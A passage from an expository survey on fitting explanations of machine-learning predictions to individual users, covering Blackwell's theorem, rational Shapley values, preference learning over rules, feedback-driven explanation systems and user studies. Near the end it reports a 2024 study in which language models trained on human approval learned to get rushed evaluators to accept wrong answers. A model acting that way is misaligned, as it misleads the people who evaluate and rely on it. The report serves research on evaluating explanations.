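In the hotel task, participants' unaided decisions reflected only about a fifth of the useful information in the reviews, so the explanations could add a lot. In the book and beer tasks, nearly all the explanations added almost nothing beyond what participants' own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the poor results in those two tasks, although they applied it only after the experiments.

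The most awkward result is that random highlighting raised accuracy by 7 points, although words picked at random can't indicate whether a review is honest. The interval also overlaps with the one for genuine highlighting. Perhaps the colours made people read more carefully or follow the model's prediction more often. A behavioural value shows that people decided better with an explanation, but not that they used its content.

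In the audit, three descriptions gave an ideal reader nearly all the available information, but the auditor's accuracy kept rising up to five descriptions. Guo and colleagues infer that the auditor was not extracting all of the information, and suggest that training might help. The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, so this result may not apply to people.

### Two patients with the same record

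Guo and colleagues average over many people, whereas Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, fits explanations to one person's beliefs and preferences. In his view, which he calls pragmatism, an explanation can be more or less appropriate depending on who requests it and why. He rejects both *objectivism*, the view that the quality of an explanation doesn't depend on its context, and *relativism*, the view that no explanation is better than any other.

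The method builds on *Shapley values*, which divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction, among the features. Each feature's share is the change in the expected prediction when we learn its value, averaged over all the orders in which we could learn the features. Take a loan applicant with a steady income and arrears. The average approval rate is ¼, and his prediction is 0. If we learn his income first, the expected rate rises from ¼ to ½. If we learn it after the arrears, the rate stays at 0. Averaging these two changes gives his income a share of +⅛. His arrears get −⅜, and the two shares add up to −¼.

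If we compare him only with approved applicants, whose rate is 1, his income gets 0 and his arrears get −1. Both calculations are correct, but this one shows him more clearly how he differs from people who got the loan. Watson's method uses the user's beliefs and payoffs to look for the comparison group whose Shapley values lead to the highest expected payoff for that user.

One example uses a German credit dataset and an applicant whom Watson calls Ruth. The model gives her a success probability of 0.73, just below the 0.74 needed for approval but above the average of 0.70. Ordinary Shapley values would explain why she did slightly better than average, which isn't what she wants to know. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants with similar demographics. Her age counts against her most (−0.168), but she can't change that. The next largest factor is the length of her loan (−0.115),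 which is about twice the average for the group. Ruth can use this information because she is in a hurry to buy a house and would rather change the terms of the loan than save more.

Watson also imagines two patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical records and the same poor prognosis for diabetes. Bert can't imagine living without bread and pasta, while Ernie lives on meat. Lowering either body mass index or blood pressure would be enough to improve the prediction. A low-fat diet, which suits Bert, is slightly better for losing weight, while a low-carbohydrate diet, which suits Ernie, also lowers blood pressure. Bert's explanation gives body mass index a weight of 95 and blood pressure 29, and Ernie's gives them 43 and 67.

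The model works the same way for both patients. Their preferences affect only which comparison each patient sees, not whether lower blood pressure would improve the prediction.

Users might try one comparison after another until they find an explanation they like. Watson replies that sometimes no cases will fit a user's comparison, that statistical tests can expose results based on only a few cases, and that users have to state their comparisons openly, so others can object. This seems a reasonable answer for a defendant and a company arguing in court, but it is less reassuring for Ernie, who may have nobody to argue with. Watson also invented these users' payoffs, and he concedes that real people may not know all their options in advance.

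### When one explanation is better for everyone

Not every comparison depends on the user's payoffs. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s exactly when one source of information is at least as valuable as another to everybody. Call such a source a *signal*. It sends a message that depends, perhaps partly by chance, on the state of the world. A signal Q is a *garbling* of a signal P if someone who received only P's messages could produce Q from them, by discarding information or adding random noise. Blackwell's theorem is that two statements are equivalent:

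1. In every decision problem, and whatever the user believes beforehand, the best average payoff with P is at least as high as the best average payoff with Q.
2. Q is a garbling of P.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this an objective criterion for when more information is "unambiguously better". If Q is a garbling of P, it can't be worth more than P, because a user who has P can garble it herself and then act as she would have acted on Q. Conversely, if Q is not a garbling of P, Q does better in some decision problem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a geometric proof. The strategies that P makes possible form a convex set. If Q allows a strategy outside that set, a flat surface separates that strategy from the set, and the direction of the surface supplies the payoffs for a problem in which Q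 does better.

In the loan example, the state is the applicant's combination of income and arrears. The table shows how often a perfect guesser would be right in three decision problems, starting with no information about the applicant:

| What the user learns | Guess the income | Guess the arrears | Guess the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | ½ | ½ | ¾ |
| income (x₁) | 1 | ½ | ¾ |
| arrears (x₂) | ½ | 1 | ¾ |
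| the model's decision | ¾ | ¾ | 1 |
| income and arrears | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Learning both features is at least as good as anything else in each column. By Blackwell's theorem, the same holds in every other decision problem, since anyone who knows both features can ignore one of them or work out the decision. We can't rank income against arrears, because each is better in one of the first two columns. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out that if two payoff functions strictly rank a pair of signals in opposite orders, neither signal is a garbling of the other. The Blackwell order is therefore *partial*, leaving many pairs unranked.

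Counting bits would rank every pair of explanations, but it would rank some wrongly for some users. Learning the income removes one bit of uncertainty about the combination, while learning the decision removes only 0.811 bits. Yet learning the decision is more useful to a user who has to guess it. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) makes the general point that the amount of information matters less than how much of it is relevant to the decision.

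The theorem also gives accuracy a value that doesn't depend on the user. Suppose one version of an explanation reports the arrears correctly, and another gets them wrong at random in one case in ten. The second is a garbling of the first, so no ideal user has a reason to prefer it.

The ranking depends on what we count as the state. If the only unknown were the model's decision, income and arrears would be equally informative, because approved applicants always have a steady income and no arrears, while a third of refused applicants have a steady income and a third have no arrears. But the clerk with the payslips would still gain from hearing about arrears and not about income. For a ranking to cover users with different knowledge, the state has to include everything they might already know or care about.

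Nobody can test an explanation on every decision problem. When the state has only two possible values, such as diseased or healthy, Guo and colleagues check only problems in which the user switches from one action to another at a certain probability. For example, one doctor might order a biopsy when the risk reaches 5%, and another might wait until it reaches 60%. If one explanation does at least as well as another at every such threshold, it does at least as well in every decision problem about that state.

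### Averages and ideal users

Blackwell's theorem compares average payoffs before anyone knows what the message will be. Suppose that applying for a loan costs £40, and that the loan is worth £100 to an applicant. With a ¼ chance of approval she doesn't apply, because she would lose £15 on average. If the lender tells her that her income counts as steady, her chance rises to ½ and her expected gain to £10, so she applies. But if the lender then rejects her because of an old unpaid bill she had forgotten, she loses £40 that she would have kept if she hadn't been told about her income. Telling all applicants about their income is still worth £5 each on average, since half of them hear good news and gain £10 on average. The theorem guarantees only that this average can't be negative.

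The theorem also assumes ideal users. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states it for Bayesian decision-makers, who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Reading also takes them no time or effort. The underground map is a garbling of an accurate map, so ideal passengers would have no reason to prefer it, but real passengers find it easier to use.

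Information can even lower an erratic user's average score, which could not happen to an ideal user. Suppose a user who chooses as Bob does, with β = 1, can either do nothing, which scores 0, or take an option that is equally likely to score 3 or 5. If she doesn't know which it will score, she takes the option 98.2% of the time and averages 3.93. If she is told, she takes it 95.3% of the time when it scores 3 and 99.3% of the time when it scores 5, and her average falls slightly, to 3.91.

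Guo and colleagues describe several ways people fall short of the ideal. Some get only imprecise information from the features, and an explanation helps them if it is easier to use than the features. Others judge the probabilities correctly but choose badly, and an explanation may help them recognise when the model's prediction is right. People with no idea how predictions, explanations and outcomes are related can't benefit in either way. They need more direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

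A lender therefore can't conclude from the table that it should always send both facts. Harding and colleagues subtract a penalty for the effort of producing and understanding each message, and a large enough penalty makes a shorter message better even if it leaves out something useful. In their example, two housemates each took some of Bob's milk. Naming both is more useful, but naming one can be better if the penalty for the longer message is large enough. The size of the penalty depends partly on who has to read the message.

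### Wanting to know without having to decide

People often ask why something happened when they have nothing to decide. A woman whose application failed may since have borrowed the money elsewhere and still want to know what went wrong. If the value of an explanation lies in better decisions, it is hard to see what any explanation could be worth to her. Harding and colleagues accept that most why-questions don't come with a particular choice attached. Someone who had one in mind, they point out, could skip the explanation and ask for advice. Their reply is that a decision problem can be abstract, and they propose a general-purpose one, the *manipulation game*:

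1. The user picks one factor to change.
2. We consider all the situations that could have arisen, weighted by how likely each one is.
3. The user's score is the share of situations in which changing that factor would change the outcome.

Suppose one house in five has a thatched roof and there is a drought 60% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference only during a drought (a score of 0.6), and changing the weather makes a difference only to thatched houses (0.2), so Alice should cite the thatch. If either cause is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought (0.4), and changing the weather makes a difference only to houses without thatch (0.8), so she should cite the drought. This fits psychologists' finding that people tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needed both causes, and the usual one when either was enough.

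The game is a good answer to the objection that explanations are worthless to people who are merely curious. It also removes much of the dependence on the user. Once we know how common each situation is, the score for changing a factor depends only on the causal structure or, when explaining a prediction, on the model. A lender could therefore calculate the scores without asking applicants what they wanted. Users still differ in what they already know, and so in which message would improve their choice of factor.

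The disadvantage is that the game doesn't take into account the user's actual situation. If nine applicants in ten have a steady income, changing the arrears alters the loan decision for 90% of applicants and changing the income alters it for 50%, so citing the arrears is the better move in the game. But clearing the arrears alone would not help the applicant who has arrears and no steady income. She would learn something true about the model in general, but she might misunderstand why she was refused. Harding and colleagues suggest extending the game to cover questions about what would have happened if things had been different, but they leave this for future work.

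Curious people probably don't always want control, either. Harding and colleagues discuss a scientist who looks for an explanation with nobody to tell it to. They describe her as trying to be able to answer a why-question from an imagined listener, who presumably has goals like hers. That seems a roundabout way to describe someone who just wants to know.

Guo and colleagues' framework allows a simpler task, in which the user's payoff depends on the accuracy of her beliefs. They use *proper scoring rules*, under which nobody can expect to score higher by misreporting her beliefs. This would cover a woman who only wants to be right about her refusal. But somebody has to decide which beliefs to score. Scoring only her belief about whether the model refuses people like her would, like counting bits, fail to distinguish causes from signs. To reward her for knowing why, the rule would have to score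 her beliefs about what the model would have done with a different file.

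## Learning explanations and models from a user's feedback

A system that counts bits or payoffs for a particular user first has to know something about that user. Few people could write down their payoffs or list everything they know. They find it much easier to react to something, for instance by guessing what the model will do with a case or by saying which of two explanations is clearer. A system can treat these reactions as *feedback* and learn from them. Four kinds of feedback lead the system to change four different things:

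| What the user returns | Example | What the system changes |
|---|---|---|
| a signal for each case | a clerk's own guess about every past applicant | the model |
| a ranking of explanations | a clerk's order of preference among five reasons for a refusal | which explanation comes first |
| a comment on a draft | "too much jargon" | the wording |
| turns in a dialogue | "I know I have arrears, but why do they matter?" | what the system explains next |

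Feedback on an explanation seldom reaches the model. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) treats this as a weakness of systems that recommend items based on images and text. If such a system produces the explanation last, a user who corrects it has hardly any influence on what the model learns, and the model may keep relying on a wrong attribute or an irrelevant part of an image. But changing the model at one user's request can affect other people.

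### Training a model to suit one user

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on past cases, a principle that statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for predictions that the user could not have foreseen. Their method, *explainable empirical risk minimisation*, chooses the model h that minimises

L(h) + λ H(h | u).

L(h) is the average error, and H(h | u) is the conditional entropy of the model's predictions given the user signal. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalises this entropy. When λ is 0, training minimises only the error. As λ grows, the model becomes more predictable to the user and usually less accurate. One can also minimise the error subject to an upper limit on H(h | u). Jung and Nardelli use the user signal to choose explanations for a trained model, whereas here the signal changes the model's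 predictions.

The idea is that a user can follow a model more easily if it gives similar predictions for cases she regards as similar. Zhang and colleagues allow almost any signal from the user, including survey answers, brain recordings and facial expressions. They point out that a signal that tracks the right answers may even improve the model, because it adds an expert's knowledge, but a poor signal can make the model less accurate.

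They work out the cost exactly for a model with one feature. Suppose the model predicts a number y as w times a feature x. The feature, the number and the user signal u follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance of x and y is 0.8. The average squared error is then

1 − 1.6w + w²,

which is smallest at w = 0.8, where it equals 0.36. If ρ is the correlation between the feature and the user signal, the variance left in the prediction for someone who knows the signal is

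σ²(ŷ | u) = w²(1 − ρ²).

Capping this variance is equivalent to capping the conditional entropy. With a cap of 0.16, two users would get different models:

| Correlation of signal and feature | Largest weight allowed | Weight chosen | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

The cap doesn't change the error of the user with the better signal, but it raises the other user's error by a quarter. A penalty lowers both users' weights. With λ at about 0.94 and the variance itself as the penalty, the user with correlation 0.6 again gets a weight of 0.5. The weight of the user with the better signal falls to 0.68, and her error rises to about 0.37.

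The user with correlation 0.6 gains less than the lower variance suggests. Her new model's predictions are the old ones multiplied by 0.625, so their correlation with her signal is still 0.6, and she can't tell any better than before which cases will get high predictions. Her errors are smaller only because all the predictions are now closer to zero.

With more features, training can also move weight towards the features that the user knows about, as well as shrink the predictions. Suppose the two-condition loan rule is always right about who will repay. It leaves the clerk with the payslips 0.5 bits of uncertainty. A rule that approves everyone with a steady income leaves her none but is wrong about a quarter of applicants. If the error is the share of wrong decisions, training will produce the simpler rule once λ is above 0.5. By the same reasoning, her colleague with the credit file would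 get a model that approves everyone without arrears. The first clerk's model would then approve an applicant with a steady income and arrears, while her colleague's would reject the same applicant, which is much harder to defend than giving the clerks different explanations of the same decision.

### What the penalty rewards

A model that always makes the same prediction gets the best possible explainability score, because nobody is uncertain about what it will predict. In the one-feature example, this model has a weight of 0, which leaves no variance for any user but raises the error to 1. In the loan example, a model that refuses everyone is wrong about a quarter of applicants but leaves the clerk with no uncertainty, so the formula gives it the same score as the rule that approves everyone with a steady income. Zhang and colleagues rely on the error term to keep training away from useless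 models. That is a reasonable way to balance two aims, but the penalty is a doubtful definition of explainability, since applicants would still want to know why the model refused them.

The formula also uses only the square of ρ, so a user signal with a correlation of −0.9 scores as well as one with a correlation of 0.9. Jung and Nardelli's measure has the same fault, but here it affects training. A user who expects high predictions where the model makes low ones would get the ordinary model and a high score for its explainability to her. Penalising the distance between each prediction and the signal itself would avoid this, but the user would then have to give her guesses on the model's scale, and training would pull the model towards her mistakes.

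The score for a numerical prediction also depends on the unit. Converting a temperature forecast from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies its variance by 3.24 and raises its conditional entropy by about 0.85 bits, although the forecast is the same. A model that falls under a cap in Celsius might therefore exceed it in Fahrenheit, a problem that yes/no predictions don't have.

Neither experiment used a signal from a real user. In one, Zhang and colleagues predict a day's highest temperature at Nuuksio, in Finland, from its lowest. They simulate the user's signal by adding random noise to the highest temperature, so the simulated user already roughly knows the answer. They find that the error falls as the cap loosens, until the cap allows the ordinary weight, but this already follows from the formula.

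The other experiment classifies tweets as appropriate or inappropriate. The user signal is 1 if a tweet contains any of the five words that occur most often in inappropriate tweets. Zhang and colleagues put the user signal at the top of a decision tree and train a separate tree for each of its two values. Since a yes/no test adds at most 1 bit of entropy, they use the number of further tests to estimate H(h | u), and cap it at 2 bits. But a yes/no prediction never has more than 1 bit of entropy, so a 2-bit cap on H(h | u) cannot exclude any model. The tree is instead restricted by the limit of two further tests, which depends only on the model.

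The resulting tree classified 92.9% of held-out tweets correctly. The 2022 revision gives no figure for a tree without the limit, so we can't tell how the limit affected accuracy. The tree also needs the user signal for every new tweet. A computer can easily search for five words, but a real user would have to look at each tweet before the model could classify it. The peer-reviewed version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 covers the same two applications.

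### Ranking explanations

Users can also say which explanations they prefer while the model stays the same. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne et al., 2025) gives a Sudoku example with two explanations of why a cell must contain a 6. One uses four digits already in the grid and three constraints, such as the rule that a row can't repeat a digit. The other uses eight digits but only one constraint. The first has fewer parts, but Foschini and colleagues consider the second easier to understand, so a definition based only on the number of parts would favor the harder explanation.

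Their method learns how much each kind of part matters to a user. It scores an explanation by a weighted sum of its counts, where lower is better. Suppose both weights start at 1, so the explanation with three constraints scores 7 and the one with a single constraint scores 9. The user says she prefers the latter. The method then takes the counts of the explanation she rejected, subtracts the counts of the one she chose, and adds a fraction of the difference to the weights. If the fraction is 0.15,

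new weights = (1, 1) + 0.15 × [(4, 3) − (8, 1)] = (0.4, 1.3).

The scores become 5.5 and 4.5, so the system's ranking now matches hers. To avoid wasting her time, the system always makes the second explanation it offers better than the first on at least one count. Foschini and colleagues report that their method consistently produced better explanations than the standard approach to learning such preferences, with both simulated and real users.

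Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, apply preference learning to the predictions of a neural network:

1. Find if-then rules that match the network's predictions in the data without exception.
2. For the case in question, collect the rules that apply to it.
3. Ask the user to rank a few of them.
4. Find weights that reproduce her ranking.
5. Use those weights to score all the rules that apply, and show her the highest-scoring ones.

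The score, or utility, of a rule r is additive, which means that each of its qualities contributes separately:

U(r) = Σ wⱼ + w_s · support + w_c · confirmation − w_l · length.

The sum runs over the features that the rule mentions. *Support* is the share of all cases that the rule fits. *Confirmation* is the share of cases with the outcome the rule predicts that meet its conditions, minus the share of other cases that meet them. *Length* is the number of conditions divided by the largest possible number. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1.

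Many sets of weights may reproduce the same ranking. One way to choose among them is to make the smallest gap between neighbouring rules in the user's ranking as large as possible:

maximise ε, subject to U(rₖ) ≥ U(rₖ₊₁) + ε for each neighbouring pair.

This is a *linear programme*, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. Greco and colleagues also try averaging 10,000 randomly sampled sets of weights that fit the ranking.

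In a small example, the network classifies a breast tumour as benign. Greco and colleagues say that 16 rules apply to it, but their table and both of their rankings contain 15. A simulated user ranks ten of the rules, and the system then ranks them all. To compare this ranking with the user's true one, Greco and colleagues use Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. They report 0.4095, a mediocre result. Yet the rankings they print disagree on only three of the 105 pairs of rules, which gives

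τ = (102 − 3) / 105 ≈ 0.94.

You get 0.4095 if you correlate the rules' identifying numbers position by position, for example pairing 3 with 11 because rules 3 and 11 are each second in their lists. The method therefore did much better in this example than Greco and colleagues report. If they used the same calculation in their larger experiments, the rank correlations there are unreliable too.

The system recovered the user's weights much less well than her ranking. Length had the largest weight in her true utility (0.157), but the system gave it 0. It also gave support 0 instead of 0.114, and confirmation 0.180 instead of 0.003. The error over length had little effect on the ranking because 12 of the 15 rules have three conditions, so length can't affect their order relative to each other. Greco and colleagues call support and confirmation strongly correlated, but for these rules they are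 proportional. When a rule has no exceptions, its confirmation is its support divided by the share of cases with the prediction it gives. In the example, confirmation is always about 1.55 times support. No ranking of rules like these could show how much weight the user gives to each of the two.

Wrong weights can thus give a nearly right ranking, which is good enough to explain this tumour. But the weights don't reliably show what the user values, and they might fail on a case where the rules differ more in length.

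The larger experiments use data on customers who leave a bank or a telephone company and on applicants for home-equity credit. The system's five top rules largely matched the user's true top five and often included rules she had not ranked. Greco and colleagues suggest asking for a ranking of about 7 to 12 rules as a compromise between accuracy and effort.

However, all these users were simulated. Each one had random weights in the same formula the system was trying to fit, and applied them without error. Real people may not fit the formula. For example, a clerk might want a rule to mention income only if it also mentions arrears, which a sum of separate weights can't express. Greco and colleagues leave experiments with people for future work.

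### Accurate explanations that leave something out

People may prefer an explanation for reasons unrelated to understanding the model. For example, the rules "if there are arrears, refuse" and "if the income is unsteady, refuse" both match the loan model without exception, and both apply to the applicant who has arrears and an irregular income. If she is embarrassed about her debts and ranks the rules about income first, the system will learn to tell her about her income. She will like this explanation and it will be accurate, but once her income is steady, the model will refuse her again because of her arrears.

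The same thing can happen when the person who ranks the explanations isn't the one who needs them. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone over 70, and everyone in its data who lives on a pension happens to be over 70. The rule "if the income is a pension, refuse" then has no exceptions in the data. A loan officer who would rather not mention age could rank the pension rules first, and the system would learn to give them to applicants. Every explanation would match the model's decisions, but none would reveal that the model uses age. A 60-year-old pensioner might not apply, although the model could well have approved her.

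Greco and colleagues say that allowing no exceptions guarantees "perfect fidelity", but it guarantees only that each rule agrees with the network's predictions on the data. A rule can do this and still cite a feature that the network ignores, like Rudin's mimic that uses race. Checking each rule by itself also wouldn't reveal what the user's ranking has left out.

*Selective Explanations* (2023) describes a milder kind of selection. The user gives input on a small sample of cases, and a separate model predicts which features she would consider relevant in a new case. The system prioritizes those features in the original explanation. She can still find the others if the system only makes them less prominent. But when a model goes wrong by relying on an irrelevant feature, she most needs to see that feature, which she would not have considered relevant.

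Users' preferences do less damage if certain facts must stay in the explanation. A lender could let applicants choose the order and style of an explanation but require every version to list everything the applicant would have to change to get the loan.

### Comments on a draft

*PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a requirement of this kind. Standard tools work out how much each feature contributed to a prediction and which changes to the features would reverse it. A language model then turns the results into a written explanation. Four numbers between 0 and 1 control how technical the text is, how wordy it is, how deeply it analyses connections between factors, and how much it focuses on what to do next. The starting values are based on a typical reader, such as a patient or a clinician.

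The system checks each draft before the user sees it. One program compares the numbers in the text with the output of the explanation tools and checks that the draft names every feature that would have to change. Another language model checks whether the style is close enough to the target. If a draft fails, the system sends it back with corrections, up to ten times.

The user then comments in ordinary language. A language model translates the comment into a change Δ for each style number, between −1 and 1, and the system updates the number s by

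s_new = s + 0.2 Δ,

cutting off the result at 0 or 1. Suppose the technical level is 0.7 and the user complains about jargon. If the translation is Δ = −1, the level falls to 0.5, and a second complaint would lower it to 0.3. The small step means that one badly translated comment can't do much harm, but a user whose needs are far from the starting point has to comment several times.

Vineis and colleagues compare the system with a single unchecked draft on two tasks, predicting diabetes and predicting loan defaults, with two language models. The table shows the share of texts that passed each check:

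| Task and language model | All changes named: one draft | All changes named: PONTE | Style on target: one draft | Style on target: PONTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Kimi-k2.5 | 80% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Diabetes, GPT-OSS | 95% | 97% | 39% | 94% |
| Credit, Kimi-k2.5 | 88% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Credit, GPT-OSS | 91% | 98% | 86% | 99% |

The numbers in the text were already right in 96% to 99% of the single drafts, and PONTE raised this to 100%. These gains are partly built in, because the system rejects drafts that fail the same checks. It is more informative that little redrafting was needed. Successful runs took fewer than two steps on average, and at most 5% of runs failed.

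The applicant with two problems can reverse the refusal only by changing both features, so her letter would have to mention both, whatever style she asked for. But the check covers only the set of changes that the tools propose. If a patient could improve his prognosis by lowering either his weight or his blood pressure, a text that mentions only one would pass. The checks also compare the text with the explanation tools' output, not with the model itself. Vineis and colleagues assume that the tools are reliable, so if a tool gives a feature the wrong importance, the system will repeat the mistake.

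Three people tested the feedback loop by playing assigned roles, such as patient or bank officer. They reached the target style in 75% of the diabetes runs and all the loan runs, and the successful runs took about two rounds of comments on average. Another 17 people, also playing roles, rated the style of finished texts. Their ratings were closest to the target for technical level (an agreement score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect) and furthest from it for depth (0.69). Most also called the texts clear and satisfactory, though such ratings may not reflect understanding. Because everyone was playing a role, the tests show that the system can reach a given style, but not that real patients would ask for the style that helps them most.

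*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) builds a profile of how a user organised information in her earlier interpretations, and uses it to order the sentences in new explanations. It uses this profile instead of asking her for a style, on the grounds that what people say they prefer doesn't necessarily show how they put information together.

### Turns in a dialogue

A comment such as "I don't get it" could mean that the wording is bad or that the user lacks a fact. Luo, Studer and Dastani, in *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, focus on missing facts. In their logic, an explanation is a tree of statements that leads from premises to a claim. The user understands it if and only if she can justify every premise and every step. She gives feedback by marking each statement 1 if she can justify it and 0 if she can't. If she marks a statement 0, she must also mark everything that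 depends on it 0.

In their example, a sick person asks a chatbot why she should drink more water. The chatbot says that being sick can lead to fluid loss, and that drinking replaces the fluid. She marks "sick" 1, "fluid loss" 0 and "drink water" 0. The chatbot can infer that she knows she is sick but can't follow the step from sickness to fluid loss. It learns nothing about whether she can follow the step from fluid loss to drinking, because she didn't reach that step.

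The chatbot can now either explain the missing step or look for another route to the original claim. Luo and colleagues tell it to choose the explanation with the fewest parts that the user might not be able to justify and, in a tie, the one with the fewest steps. Explaining fluid loss would be complicated, so the chatbot says that being sick can make her thirsty and that she should therefore drink. She marks all three statements 1, and the conversation ends.

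Luo and colleagues prove that such a conversation can always end with the user able to justify the claim, provided the explainer knows an explanation that she understands. The proof works because each claim has only finitely many explanations and truthful feedback never leads the explainer to discard one that the user understands, so the explainer eventually finds one. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this will take, and if no such explanation exists, the explainer eventually runs out of explanations to offer.

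The proof also assumes that feedback is truthful, and people often say they understand when they don't. An applicant who wants to get off the phone might mark everything 1, and the conversation would end before she had understood anything. An applicant who lacks confidence might mark a step 0 although she could follow it. The explainer would then discard every explanation that uses this step, perhaps including the only one that would have worked.

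Even when the user answers truthfully, the explanation she ends up with may not be the reason for the output. If the chatbot recommended water because of fluid loss, the explanation about thirst justifies the advice but isn't why the chatbot gave it. Similarly, if an applicant has problems with both arrears and income and doesn't follow an explanation about arrears, the lender could switch to one about income. She could then justify the refusal, but she would know only one of the two problems she has to fix. To explain a model, the dialogue would also have to require each route to describe how the model reached its prediction.

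Luo and colleagues also distinguish understanding an explanation from accepting it, and they plan to add acceptance to their logic. A police officer can understand that a driver was speeding because he was on his way to a party, but she won't accept that as an excuse. Similarly, an applicant might follow every step from her arrears to the refusal and still object that one late bill isn't a reason to turn anyone down.

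## What experiments with users show

A system that learns from user feedback can learn to give poor explanations even if its users are honest. They may believe they understand an explanation when they don't, or prefer one that leads them to worse decisions. Researchers can check for this by measuring people's opinions of an explanation separately from what they learn from it and how well they make decisions with it.

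### Feeling that one understands

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 people to play moderators at a social media company. A model had labelled 100 comments toxic or non-toxic, and each participant had 20 minutes to check as many as they could. For every comment, LIME highlighted the ten words that mattered most to the label, and a bar chart showed their weights. Afterwards the participants rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 5. They then answered 12 questions about it, worth 15 points in total, such as which label it would give a comment containing certain words.

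People's ratings of their own understanding had practically no correlation with their test scores (0.014). Trust in the system rose slightly with the ratings (0.204) but not with the test scores (0.029). A single five-point rating is a crude measure, which weakens correlations. But with 149 people, the 95% interval for the correlation between ratings and test scores runs only from about −0.15 to 0.17. Even if crude measurement had halved the correlation, the true figure would probably be no higher than about 0.35.

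In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues showed SHAP explanations of single predictions to people without technical training, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 online. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. Psychologists call this kind of overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. The result suggests that researchers could easily improve any questionnaire by testing participants' understanding before asking them to rate it.

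Nimmo and colleagues' correlation compares people with one another, but a system that chooses between explanations needs people to give the better explanation the higher mark. One user might give every explanation a 4 or a 5, and another a 1 or a 2. We couldn't tell from their marks which of them understood more, but both could still rate the clearer explanation higher.

### Plates of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people rank the better explanation first. Participants saw 24 photographs of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. The AI misjudged a quarter of the plates. For half the photographs, it showed four other plates it treated as similar, which the researchers call an *inductive* explanation. For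 the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised, which they call a *deductive* explanation.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers call this a *proxy task* because it stands in for the decision that users would really face. In the other experiment, 102 people made their own judgments about the plates: 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI.

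| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the plate: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the plate, AI right: correct answers | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the plate, AI wrong: correct answers | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the similar plates in the prediction task, but most preferred the ingredient lists when they had to judge the plates. Yet they noticed the AI's mistakes less often with the lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people who could skip them followed the AI. They did not test this directly, but when 11 other people judged the plates while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, perhaps because talking made them attend to the explanations.

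This experiment supports only limited conclusions. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17 out of 5) and gave more correct answers (74% against 68%), so their ratings matched their performance on the larger question of whether to explain at all. Which explanation is better also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Taking the averages in the table at face value, the ingredient lists would lead to more correct answers overall if the AI erred in fewer than one case in six. At the actual rate of one in four, the similar plates led by only about 1.5 percentage points overall, which was not a significant difference. The difference in catching errors was significant, and Buçinca and colleagues obtained the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

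*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) also found that the explanations people prefer can differ from those that increase their trust. It studied explanations of why a software agent did one thing rather than another. Participants did not consistently prefer these to full explanations, but they trusted the agent more after reading them. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. Because the agent was trustworthy, a system that gave people the explanations they said they preferred could have left them with a less accurate view of it.

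### Explanations without content

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues added placebic explanations to a system that recommended healthy choices. According to Shymanski and colleagues, the placebic explanations changed users' reported trust as much as real ones did. But in both their Social Security experiment and an earlier study with chess puzzles, Shymanski and colleagues found that people did significantly better on tests after informative explanations than after placebic ones.

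However, empty explanations don't always increase users' trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise reported trust in any condition, and they lowered it for the most accurate of three classifiers. Participants distrusted the worst classifier whatever explanation they were given. By contrast, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that rules, pictures and text all raised trust in a system that suggests which settings to try next. The difference may depend on how easily users can see a system's mistakes. Someone who watches a classifier fail repeatedly has better evidence than any explanation, but a loan applicant sees only one decision.

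*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written explanations of electricity forecasts helped language models judge how far off each forecast was. The models were right 41.7% of the time with the figures alone and 39.2% of the time with an explanation added, a difference that could easily be chance. Across five such tasks, the explanations never improved accuracy, and in one they made unreliable forecasts harder to spot. Because no people were tested, these results are only a reason to run the same test on people. For human users, the paper cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations led people to accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without improving the performance of the human-AI team.

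A system that learns from approval can become better at winning approval it doesn't deserve. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed this in 2024 with language models rewarded for answers that people would approve of. After training, the models did not get more answers right, but evaluators with limited time accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming problems. The evaluators judged answers, not explanations of a model's predictions, but training explanations on users' ratings could plausibly have the same effect.

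### Users who differ

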